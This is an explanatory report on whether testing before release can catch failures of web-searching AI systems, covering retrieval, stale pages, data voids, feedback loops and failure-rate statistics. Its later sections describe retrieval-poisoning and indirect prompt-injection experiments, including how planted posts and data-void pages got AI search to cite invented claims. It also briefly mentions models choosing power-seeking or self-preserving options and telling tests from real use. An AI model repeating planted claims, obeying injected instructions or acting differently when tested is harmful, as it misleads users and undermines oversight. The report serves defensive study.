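# Can pre-deployment testing catch failures that depend on the live information environment?

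## How live information enters a model's answers

A large language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. For later information, products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude search the web while composing a reply, and many of them also read users' documents or operate other software. A system's live information environment consists of the web pages, search rankings, documents and software responses it can read at the time of use. This environment changes from hour to hour, and the developer does not control most of it.

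Developers can look for faults in these systems before, during and after release. In an ordinary test before release, the developer or an outside evaluator scores the model on a prepared set of questions and tasks. The scores help the developer decide whether to release the model, hold it back or train it further. In a staged rollout, the developer releases the system to a small group of users and then to larger ones, deciding at each step whether to continue or withdraw it. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring the system's behaviour while people use it. It covers conditions that did not exist before release, but any fault it finds is already in the released product.

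A pre-deployment test uses the web as it exists at the time, but users will ask questions after the web has changed. How well the test can catch failures caused by later pages depends on how those pages get into the model's answers.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a small ferry runs to an island called Skerra (both are invented), and someone asks a chatbot whether the ferry takes electric bicycles.

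The model either searches or answers from memory. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the model searches when a request depends on current or changing facts, such as prices, news or the details of an organisation, and answers directly when it depends on established facts or mathematics. The model would therefore search if asked about a ferry's rules on batteries.

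Next the model turns the question into search queries, which can differ greatly from what the user typed. Google, in its advice to website owners, calls this query fan-out. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might produce separate queries about herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The model may also search in several rounds. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT sends a general query to a search provider, then a narrower one based on the initial results. The user's approximate location and saved memories can also shape the queries, so two people who type the same words may get different searches.

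Chen and Koudas (2026) observed this step directly in *What Drives AI Citations?* They sent 651 questions about home internet service to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, with web search on, and recorded about four queries per question. The queries kept 43% of the question's words. About 23% of the queries contained the current year, and 28% contained a brand the user had not named. The Skerra question might become "Skerra ferry e-bike policy 2026" and "Skerra ferry lithium battery rules".

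In the next step, retrieval, the system fetches outside text and places it in the model's context, which is the text the model has in front of it when it writes. In the runs by Chen and Koudas, the searches returned an average of 26 pages per question, and the answer cited three. A good deal of ranking and filtering happens between the search and the answer. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how an industrial AI search system built with the Chinese company Baidu does this. The system scores each candidate page on whether it contains anything an answer could use. It then assesses whether the source suits the question, whether the information still applies, and whether other evidence supports the claims. Finally, it trims, merges and orders the surviving passages until they fit a fixed length limit.

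It is hard to tell whether information still applies, because the date on a page is a poor guide. Zhong and colleagues point out that a new article may reproduce a policy that has lapsed, while an old policy document may still describe the rule in force. They address this by comparing the period a page's content describes with an estimated expiry date for that kind of information. The estimate can be wrong, and is most likely to be wrong when a rule has just changed.

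The model writes its answer from what is left and attaches citations. In an example from Google's developer documentation, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, the model searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner", and each of the reply's two sentences links to a web page. An answer with citations can still include material that did not come from the web. When ChatGPT's answers named a brand that the question had not mentioned, Chen and Koudas found no cited page naming that brand in 46% of cases, which means the model had supplied those names from memory.

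### Agents that also act

An agent goes through this cycle many times in one task, and it can do more than read. It works through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, written by the model, for another program to carry out an operation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the sequence:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools.
2. The model returns the name of a tool and the inputs for it.
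3. The application runs the tool and sends back the result.
4. The model either requests another tool call or writes its final reply.

The model receives a description of the tool's inputs and the results the tool returns, but not the tool's code. If the meaning of a result changes while its format stays the same, the context may not show the change.

Some tools only fetch data, such as a price or a weather report. Others change things, for example by sending an email, writing a file or updating a record. An agent with a booking tool could read the Skerra ferry's rules, buy a ticket with a bicycle space and enter the sailing in a calendar. If the page it read was wrong, the traveller would lose money, and every later step, such as a hotel reservation, would depend on a mistaken booking. Some products have a person take the final step. ChatGPT can find a restaurant table, but the user must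 confirm the details and complete the booking.

### Right on Monday, wrong on Thursday

The notation of Zhong and colleagues makes the dependence on the web easy to see. The system builds a context X from the query q and the retained documents C, within a text budget B, and the model then produces the most probable answer a*:

X = O(q, C; B), with |X| ≤ B

a* = argmax P(a | q, X), taken over all possible answers a

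O is the procedure that selects and arranges the text. Training fixes P by fixing the model's weights, and the user supplies q. The documents in C come from the web at the time of the query, so X can change overnight even if the weights and the prompt stay the same.

On Monday, the ferry operator's FAQ page lists free travel for electric bicycles on the car deck, and two travel blogs repeat this. The system retrieves all three pages and correctly answers that electric bicycles travel free. A tester who asks the question that day records a pass. The tester may also save a copy of the pages or tool responses, called a snapshot, so that others can repeat the test exactly. Tests that use the snapshot will keep producing Monday's result.

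Now imagine three different versions of the following Thursday.

- **A new rule.** A battery caught fire on board, and on Wednesday the operator banned electric bicycles. The ban is in a notice on the operator's news page, but the page of common questions still has the old rule, and one of the blogs has just republished its Skerra guide under a new date. The search returns the old page and the refreshed blog. The system answers yes, as it did on Monday, and is now wrong.
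- **A planted page.** The rule is the same as before. A bicycle-hire shop on the island has published a page titled "Can you take an e-bike on the Skerra ferry?", with the false claim that the operator forbids them. The page matches the question almost word for word and ranks high. The system answers no.
- **A returning answer.** On Tuesday another user asked the same chatbot about luggage, and it replied that bicycle batteries need a permit, which no page had ever mentioned. The user pasted the reply into a travel forum. By Thursday the forum thread is in the search index, and the permit turns up in the system's answer to the bicycle question, this time with a citation.

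The battery fire is an example of the world changing, which can happen without anyone doing anything wrong and happens quickly even in narrow technical fields. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compares snapshots of software repositories from October 2024 and October 2025. The collection for OpenAI's cookbook of programming examples grew from 537 documents to 970, and one for a Microsoft Azure search demonstration grew from 406 to 1,052. Current systems cope with much of this change. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested several chatbots over 14 days with newly written questions about emerging news, and reports average accuracy of 88.1%, with the best models at about 95%. Those questions were about news events, which many outlets cover at once, whereas a ferry's battery rule gets no such coverage.

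The hire shop's page is a form of retrieval poisoning, in which someone deliberately publishes or changes content so that a system retrieves it and gives a false or harmful answer. It works easily here because hardly anyone writes about the Skerra ferry. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) named this condition in *Data Voids*. A data void is a topic with little or no reliable content, so a few pages determine what a search returns. Their clearest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 inhabitants, for which a new website could reach the first page of results with little effort.

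Some data voids open suddenly. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, according to Golebiewski and boyd, people posting on Twitter and Reddit had pushed a false association between the gunman and the far-left label "Antifa" onto the first page of search results. Someone writing test questions that October would have had no reason to include the town. AI search has the same weakness. Liu, Hong and colleagues published posts about a concept they had made up, and eight of ten AI search platforms cited the posts within seven days (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026).

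It can be hard to tell whether someone who publishes a false claim meant to mislead a model. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, recorded a case in which Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the ordinary results, named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua that had not yet taken place. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained the claim, and the satirist was probably writing for human readers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* examines chatbots that cite Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Its small-scale analysis found little evidence that Russian actors had manipulated the chatbots by flooding the web, and it suggests that gaps in credible information can explain such citations. Blocking a hostile publisher does little if the gap remains, because another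 unreliable page can fill it.

The forum thread is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the content that it, or a later version, will retrieve. A user who republishes an answer can start the loop without an attacker or any outside event. The loop also makes the error look better supported, because a claim the system invented without a source on Tuesday has one by Thursday. Machine-written pages already reach AI answers in a related way. For questions about US politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini relied on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a competitor's model, more than ordinary Google Search did.

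A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so a different answer on a later day does not prove that the web has changed. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's search queries overlapped by only 2.7% between two runs on the same day, and its cited pages by 15%. Google's AI Overviews are steadier. When Grossman and colleagues submitted the same query twice at the same moment, the overlap in sources averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 for ordinary search results. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that every model's scores for the same items differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on one day. New material on the web could explain this, but so could model updates, changes in how a company routes requests, or the order of the items, which the researchers shuffled daily. An investigator therefore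 needs repeated runs and a record of what the system retrieved to attribute a wrong answer to the web.

### Errors with another origin

Many mistakes in AI answers have nothing to do with live information. A model can miscalculate, invent a book title or name an official who left the post years ago without reading any outside page. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) examines errors of this kind and separates answers that were once true from answers that never were. Ordinary tests catch such errors well because the cause is in the model, and testers can ask the same questions before release that users will ask afterwards. A rough check is to ask again with search and tools switched off. If the same error appears, it falls outside the subject of this report. By this standard, the ferry permit was an ordinary error when the chatbot invented it on Tuesday, and it became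 a failure of live information when the system retrieved it on Thursday.

A model with a search tool may answer from memory or search for the wrong thing, even when a current page is available. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests for this with real events that occurred after each model's knowledge cutoff. Some of its questions ask about the event directly, while others only depend on it, so the model has to discover the change without being prompted to look for it. The failure comes from the model's own search behaviour, which testers can examine before release, but they cannot know which later events will make a remembered answer false.

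## What a test before release can and cannot measure

A developer can study how a system searches and reads, but cannot study next month's web. A little notation separates the two. Let Q_t(q) be the probability that a request at time t is the question q, and let R_t(C | q) be the probability that the system then retrieves the documents C. Let f_t(q, C) be the probability that the resulting answer is false or harmful, judged by the facts at time t. The failure rate is the average of f over the questions people ask and the content the system retrieves:

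F(t) = Σ_q Σ_C Q_t(q) · R_t(C | q) · f_t(q, C)

Unless the developer changes the system after release, it will keep responding the same way to a given question and set of documents, but Q_t and R_t will keep changing. Even f_t can change, as it did when the Skerra ferry's ban made a correct answer wrong although the page the model read had not changed.

### Exposure and reaction

Take one kind of bad content, such as pages that present a lapsed rule as current. The exposure rate, e(t), is the share of requests that lead the system to such content. The conditional failure rate, c(t), is how often the system fails on those requests. If b(t) is the failure rate on all other requests, then

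F(t) = e(t) · c(t) + [1 − e(t)] · b(t)

The second part holds the ordinary errors, along with failures due to other kinds of bad content.

A tester can estimate c by writing a bad page and putting it in front of the system, without waiting for the web to produce one. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 300 harmless questions. For each question, a language model wrote one unreliable web page, and the researchers added it to the genuine results of the agent's first search. The pages covered five risks, including misinformation, advertising and indirect prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in outside content that a model obeys as if its user had given them. Failure rates varied widely across 17 models and three agent designs. The highest was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, in a design that searches for the user's exact words and gives the results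 to the model. Agents built on GPT-5 did well on both safety and helpfulness.

The 90.5% failure rate is probably higher than the rate for unreliable pages in general. Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if a baseline agent had behaved safely without the page and been misled by it.

No such experiment exists for the exposure rate, because the rate depends on future requests and on pages not yet published. A tester can measure today's value, at least approximately. Dong and colleagues also found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results for ordinary queries, or 4.3%, came from content farms and similar low-credibility sites. Multiplying 4.3% by 90.5% would be a mistake, because the first figure counts search results rather than requests, and an average content farm differs from a page written to cause a particular failure. Even a properly matched exposure rate would describe only the period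 in which it was measured.

Suppose the conditional rate for some kind of page is 0.3 in a test, and the released system then handles a billion requests. The table gives the expected number of failures from that kind of page, with a second column for a rate of 0.6.

| Exposure rate | Requests exposed | Failures if c = 0.3 | Failures if c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
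| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |

The developer would have the same test result whether 3,000 or 300,000 failures followed. Which row comes true depends on what people publish, what search engines rank highly and what users ask about. It can also depend on the system's own answers, once people republish them. This is called performative prediction, in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. The exposure rate can change quickly. Google repeated a scan of an archive of the public web and found that malicious prompt injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

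The 0.6 column is included because the conditional rate, c, can be higher than the measured one. The measured rate is an average over the bad pages the system meets, and an attacker chooses those pages. Someone with access to the released product can try twenty versions of a page and publish the one that works best. SafeSearch used the same pages for every agent, and the researchers did not ask for persuasive ones. Dong and colleagues describe their aim as characterising the lower bound of an agent's safety, but finding that bound would require the worst page that anyone could write. The only certain ceiling on c is 1. An attacker can therefore multiply a measured rate of 0.3 by at most about 3.3 for each exposed request, but could multiply a measured rate of 0.006 by more than 160.

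For prompt injection, researchers have measured something close to both factors. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) scanned 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses. The study then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections, with each page in four formats. Small models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of trials and closed-source models in 0.6%.

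The exposure rate may differ from eight in a million, since people do not draw pages at random from an archive. Khodayari and colleagues found injections less often on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, but job listings had higher rates even among popular sites. An agent that screens job advertisements would presumably meet more injections than a chatbot that answers questions about football. The conditional rate, c, also depended on the page's format. Across all 13 models, compliance was 3.9% when the page arrived as plain text and 1.1% when it arrived as HTML, whose markup helps to reveal that an instruction was hidden. A developer who changes how pages reach the model after testing therefore needs to measure c again.

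### What a test without failures can support

Surgeons have a similar problem when they report a series of operations with no complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a formula for this case, often called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n trials, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

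The derivation is short. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A test of 3,000 requests with no failures therefore supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which could still mean up to a million failures over a billion requests.

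The bound applies only to the value of p during the trials. For a system that searches the web, p is F(t) on the day of the test, given that day's questions and pages. A surgeon can apply the bound to next year's patients with some confidence because human anatomy will be much the same. But the operator of the Skerra ferry can change its rules from one day to the next, so a bound measured before the change may not hold after it. Testing on a snapshot adds another limitation, because 3,000 runs against a single saved copy of the web sample the model's random variation 3,000 times but the environment only once.

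The same arithmetic is a good reason to supply bad content deliberately. With an exposure rate of 1 in 100,000 and a conditional rate of 0.3, this kind of page causes three failures per million requests. A tester would need about a million ordinary requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, but only nine trials with the page planted. If 300 trials with varied planted pages produce no failures, then by the rule of three the conditional rate for pages of that sort is probably below 1%. This estimate holds however common such pages currently are, but it depends on the planted pages resembling the ones that people will later publish.

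### A bound on errors after the world changes

Learning theory has a standard result about moving from one set of conditions to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered cases such as a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then goes to work for a new user. They call the original conditions the source domain, S, and the new ones the target domain, T. For a yes-or-no classifier h, which belongs to a class of possible classifiers H, the bound is

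ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

- **ε_T(h)** is the target error, the probability that h is wrong under the new conditions.
- **ε_S(h)** is the source error, the probability that h is wrong under the original conditions.
- **d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)** is a measure of how far the two sets of inputs differ. Take any two classifiers in H, and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces.
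- **λ** is the smallest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls it the shared-solution error.

When researchers estimate the divergence from samples, the bound gains a further term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The formula is more helpful as a list of what one would have to know than as a way to calculate a useful guarantee for ChatGPT, because a chatbot is not a yes-or-no classifier from a simple class. Let Monday on Skerra be the source, Thursday the target, and h a system that reads the question and the retrieved pages and answers yes or no.

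An ordinary test on Monday estimates the source error. The divergence is harder to estimate. Ben-David and colleagues do it by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better this classifier does, the larger the divergence. The method doesn't need correct answers for the target domain, so it takes little work in many applications, but it does need a sample of target inputs, and on Monday nobody has Thursday's pages. The bicycle shop's false page, which did not exist on Monday, would add to the divergence.

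The new battery rule raises λ instead. If the system retrieves the same old pages on both days while the correct answer changes from yes to no, the inputs are identical and the divergence is zero. But any classifier that is right on Monday is wrong on Thursday, so λ equals 1. The bound on the error rate is then at least 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Someone who compared only the pages from the two days would not detect the problem.

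But the system will not necessarily fail when the right-hand side is large. A model that reliably ignores planted pages would stay accurate on a web full of them, even though that web was very different from the one in the test.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Even if only the number of requests changes between test and release, a small test can miss failures that are certain to appear among billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from small tests to use at that scale.

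They begin with each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a harmless answer in the test may produce a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. Even a test without a single failure therefore contains information about how close each query came. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method concentrates on those. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores the share of queries S(ψ) above a given score will often follow a simple pattern:

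log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend it to the point where S equals 1/n, which gives the score that about one query in n will exceed. They convert that score back to a probability, which is their forecast for the most dangerous query in a deployment of n queries.

They tried the method on Claude models, using machine-written queries for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across settings, the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. In a second experiment, they varied the developer's standing instructions to the model and forecast how likely it would be to choose power-seeking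 or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the misuse forecasts mostly concerned the probability of a single fixed sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) attributes this to the compute needed to sample many answers to each query, and offers a way to estimate the probability of harmful answers in general with less compute.

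The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that data from a small trial release can bring the two closer together but cannot deal with change over time, and that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. When a system uses search, its input includes the pages it retrieves, so the assumption must hold for those pages as well as for users' questions. A developer can use the method to extrapolate from a thousand requests to a hundred thousand on the same day's web, but not to the web a few days later.

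Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that even without a change in the distribution, the forecast can be far too low when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set happens to lack. The fitted line then describes only the common kinds. They tested this on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and measured risk as the probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of more than 60, although the test and deployment prompts were random subsets of the same collection and differed only in size.

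Planted web pages are rare on any given day, and a model may behave quite differently on them than on other inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can succeed from common inputs alone when the model's behaviour on them reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. They propose training the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two constructed settings. But this training also needs a large collection of inputs, and it is hard to see how it could help with a kind of page missing from that collection. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's replay of real conversations with an unreleased model also loses resolution as events become rarer.

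### How well tests have predicted behaviour so far

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. It gives three reasons. First, many benchmarks fail to measure what they claim to measure. Second, a system can score well on benchmarks and still behave badly in use. In one experiment, training language models to sound warm raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Third, tests "cannot anticipate all future failure modes", because people will use the systems in too many ways.

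This supports a cautious view, but not all of it concerns live information. The warm models' defect was in the models themselves, and a better choice of test would have found it. The same is true of the Report's example for its third reason, in which people got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. No test could have found the Skerra battery ban, because it did not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues also write that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which matters more for the conditional rate. If a model recognises a planted page as part of a test and takes extra care, the measured value of c will be too low even for that page.

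### Inputs that testers can supply now

Testing is still more useful than the unknown exposure rate might suggest, because a tester can anticipate a type of failure without predicting the specific event. Nobody could have predicted a battery fire on the Skerra ferry, but it was predictable that some operator would change a rule and forget to update an old page. A tester can invent a hundred such operators, write the old page and the new notice for each, and check which of the two the system relies on.

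The number of failures depends on the product of the two rates, so the exposure rate matters much less if the system handles the whole class well. Suppose 30,000 varied trials produce no failures. The conditional rate, c, is then probably below 1 in 10,000, and even an exposure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce fewer than 100 failures in a billion requests, as long as the real pages resemble the test pages. The developer can't control what people publish, but can keep training the model and changing how it reads pages until c is low.

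Evidence also suggests that much bad content is repetitive and long-lived. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed. Of the pages affected in October 2025 that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about 66% already contained an injection at that time. Even if none of the pages without such a copy did, that would be 59% of all affected pages. A tester who had collected injections from the web in October 2024 would have had a fair sample of what systems would encounter a year later.

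The 95% figure makes this argument look somewhat stronger than it is. The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 phrases drawn from published attacks and variations on them. This search would have missed an injection in wholly unfamiliar words, so the finding shows that known kinds of injection are repetitive, but not how many unknown kinds there are.

Some bad content also contains no sign that it is wrong. If every page the search returns repeats the old ferry rule, and none includes the notice of the ban, even a model that reads them all correctly will say bicycles are allowed. A tester can then check only whether the system mentions how old its sources are or suggests calling the operator before setting off.

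## Planted and unreliable pages in search results

Testers who give a model a planted page directly skip most of what a real publisher has to do. The bicycle-hire shop on Skerra had to put its false page online, get a search engine to index it, get the AI system to pick it from the results, and get the model to treat it as true. The attempt could have failed at any of these stages, which different companies control.

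### The stages from publication to an answer

Retrieval poisoning works only if the planted content survives every stage in turn. For a given question, the chance that it ends up in the answer is

P(in answer) = P(published) · P(indexed | published) · P(selected | indexed) · P(used | selected)

"Selected" means that the text reaches the model's context, and "used" means that the model repeats its claim.

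| Stage | Who can stop the content | What a test before release can show |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The website that hosts it | How strict the host is today |
| Indexing | The search engine | How quickly test pages enter today's index |
| Selection | The search engine's ranking and the AI company's filters | Which pages from a saved set get past the company's filters |
| Use | The model | How often the model repeats a claim it has read |

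The first three factors, together with how often people ask the question, determine the exposure rate. The last factor is close to the conditional failure rate but not identical to it, because a model can use the page by repeating its claim with a clear warning, which doesn't necessarily mislead anyone.

Early laboratory work covered only selection and use. In PoisonedRAG, a 2025 paper by Zou and colleagues, the attacker adds a few texts directly to the document store that a system searches, and the system then gives the attacker's chosen answer to particular questions. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, point out that such attacks generally assume write access to the store, which is often unrealistic when the store is private or curated. A developer can run all of such an experiment before release because it involves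 no outside website or search engine. For the same reason, it doesn't test whether a stranger's page would ever reach the model.

### How a new post gets cited

Liu and colleagues published posts about an invented concept, and within a week eight of ten AI search platforms had cited them. To work out where to publish, they had first put 120 questions to the ten platforms in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. The platforms included ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Chinese assistants Doubao and DeepSeek. The 20 most-cited sites supplied from 20.5% of citations on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Wenxin, Baidu's assistant. On average, about eight of a platform's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish.

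The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both, and 18 reviewed new posts within minutes or with no visible delay. A few were stricter. For example, Reddit expects newcomers to build a reputation score and often deletes posts, and the Chinese news platform Toutiao requires at least 1,000 followers. But someone who wants to spread a false claim can use one of the easier sites instead.

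For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles, covering three topics on each of nine platforms. Each article contained markers, which were made-up names, phrases or figures that the researchers had not found in any earlier AI answer or web search. A marker in a later answer therefore almost certainly came from the articles. Over seven days they collected 1,004 answers, of which 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a marker. The eight-in-ten figure refers to platforms that cited the invented concept at least once, so it is a poor guide to how likely any one answer was to cite it.

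The results varied widely by topic. From the day a platform first cited the posts, 62.9% of its answers about the invented concept cited them and 32.2% repeated a marker. For an opinion topic that people had already discussed widely, the figures were 18.8% and 3.5%. This fits the idea that planted pages have the most influence in a data void, although the topics also differed in other ways.

Some posts had no effect. DeepSeek cited none of the 27 articles that week. Qwen, Alibaba's assistant, cited the posts on the other two topics but never those on the invented concept. In a further test, one of ten more invented topics went unnoticed.

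The choice of site also made a large difference. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure places and posted one article from each pair on a site that AI platforms often cite and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog were not cited within a week. The Skerra hire shop would probably have done better to post its false claim on a popular forum than on its own website.

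On the platforms that cited the posts, the time from publication to first appearance in an answer ranged from a day to more than five days. Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT's citations built up around days three to five. The researchers deleted all their articles after the measurements on day 11, but Doubao still cited them on days 12 to 15. Answers may therefore take several days to change after a publisher corrects a mistake or a moderator removes a hoax.

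People sell this service under the name generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, some charging as little as $29 a month. They paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase, and only Doubao is known to have cited the posts, so it shows that the service can work but not how often it does.

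A developer could have discovered much of this before release. The survey of citations requires only a list of questions and a working search system, and it would have identified the sites where anyone can post and that the system tends to cite. The developer could also have published harmless test posts and measured how long the system took to use them, if the test ran long enough. A check of ChatGPT the day after publication would have found nothing, and a tester might have wrongly concluded that it ignores such posts. Liu and colleagues expect citations to stay concentrated, but they expect the exact rates to drift as platforms change.

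### One page in a data void

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could achieve with a single page. They devised 56 data voids in business, health, law, politics and technology, and published one page for each. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red, citing a safety study by a nonexistent professor. Other pages defined made-up terms, gave old terms new meanings, renamed familiar ideas or supported invented conspiracies.

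After 25 days, when the results had become fairly stable, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro questions in neutral, excited and sceptical wording. The planted content appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. Of all the answers, 28.6% repeated it with a link, 1.0% repeated it without one, and 1.4% only listed the page as a source.

Where the page was hosted mattered most. On a site more than six years old, the planted content appeared in 78% of Gemini's answers, 52% of Sonar Pro's and 38% of ChatGPT's. On new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google by hand, the figures were 14%, 30% and 43%. Pages on new sites that nobody had submitted never appeared, and leaving them out raises the overall rate from 31% to 42.3%. The overall rate therefore depends partly on how many of the 56 voids the researchers assigned to unsubmitted new sites. They assigned 15, and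 assigning more would have lowered the rate for the same three models.

The 31% figure also combines how often a system retrieves the planted page with how often it uses the page once retrieved. If the planted content was missing from an answer, the system may not have retrieved the page, or it may have retrieved the page and ignored it. A system that always retrieves the page and uses it 31% of the time would score the same as one that retrieves it 31% of the time and always uses it. But the second system's model is far more susceptible to planted content, and a small change in search rankings could triple its failures. The rate for unsubmitted pages was probably zero because search engines had not found them, rather than because the models rejected them.

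An AI company can separate retrieval from citation because it has its own retrieval records. Guerra and colleagues could do something similar in a side experiment with hard research questions, because ChatGPT's interface revealed which pages it had retrieved. Of the 9,587 retrieved pages in their citation analysis, ChatGPT cited 229. The experiment shows that pages can be retrieved far more often than they are cited, although a page in a data void has far fewer competitors and so presumably a much better chance of being cited once retrieved.

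In 149 answers the system repeated planted content, with or without a link, and only 26.8% of those included a warning or an expression of doubt. The other 109, or 22% of all 504 answers, presented an invented claim as if it were sound. Sceptical wording in the question did not reliably keep planted content out of the answers, but it did make warnings more common. Warnings accompanied 41% of the repeated content when the user sounded sceptical and 16% when the question was neutral, so ordinary users with no particular reason for suspicion get the least protection.

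Before release, a developer could put such pages into the model's context and count how many answers include a warning. If only about a quarter did, the developer could train the model to point out when a claim rests on a single unfamiliar source. The effect of an old domain name is harder to test in advance because it depends on how search engines rank sites at the time. The effect of breaking news is also harder to test in advance, and planted pages were most likely to succeed under that condition in this experiment.

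### Agents that write research reports

A deep-research agent breaks a question into many searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. Zhang and colleagues found that running many searches often doesn't dilute the influence of a single bad page, because the searches keep returning the same pages. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software, through three open-source agents. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses retrieved belonged to sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can post. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

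Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. An attacker needs to add only a sentence to a page that already ranks well. Zhang and colleagues wrote recommendations of about 13 words for products and businesses that do not exist, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin. To avoid misleading real people, they changed only the search results the agent received, not the live web. Whenever the chosen page appeared in the results, their software added the recommendation to its preview text.

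Unlike Guerra and colleagues, they recorded separately whether the altered text reached the agent (E) and whether the report mentioned the invented name (M). No report mentioned the name unless the altered text had reached the agent, so P(M) = P(E) · P(M | E).

| Agent | Exposure, P(E) | Mention after exposure, P(M given E) | Mention overall, P(M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
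| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

OmniThink did best after exposure to planted text. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a filtering step that keeps only the passages closest in meaning to the report section being written, which often removes the planted sentence. A test before release can find a design difference like this one, and the developer can act on it.

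The results in both columns call for some caution. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and a current model might well be harder to fool. The researchers also chose which pages to alter using the agents' own search records. An outsider would have to guess what the agents searched for, and would sometimes be wrong.

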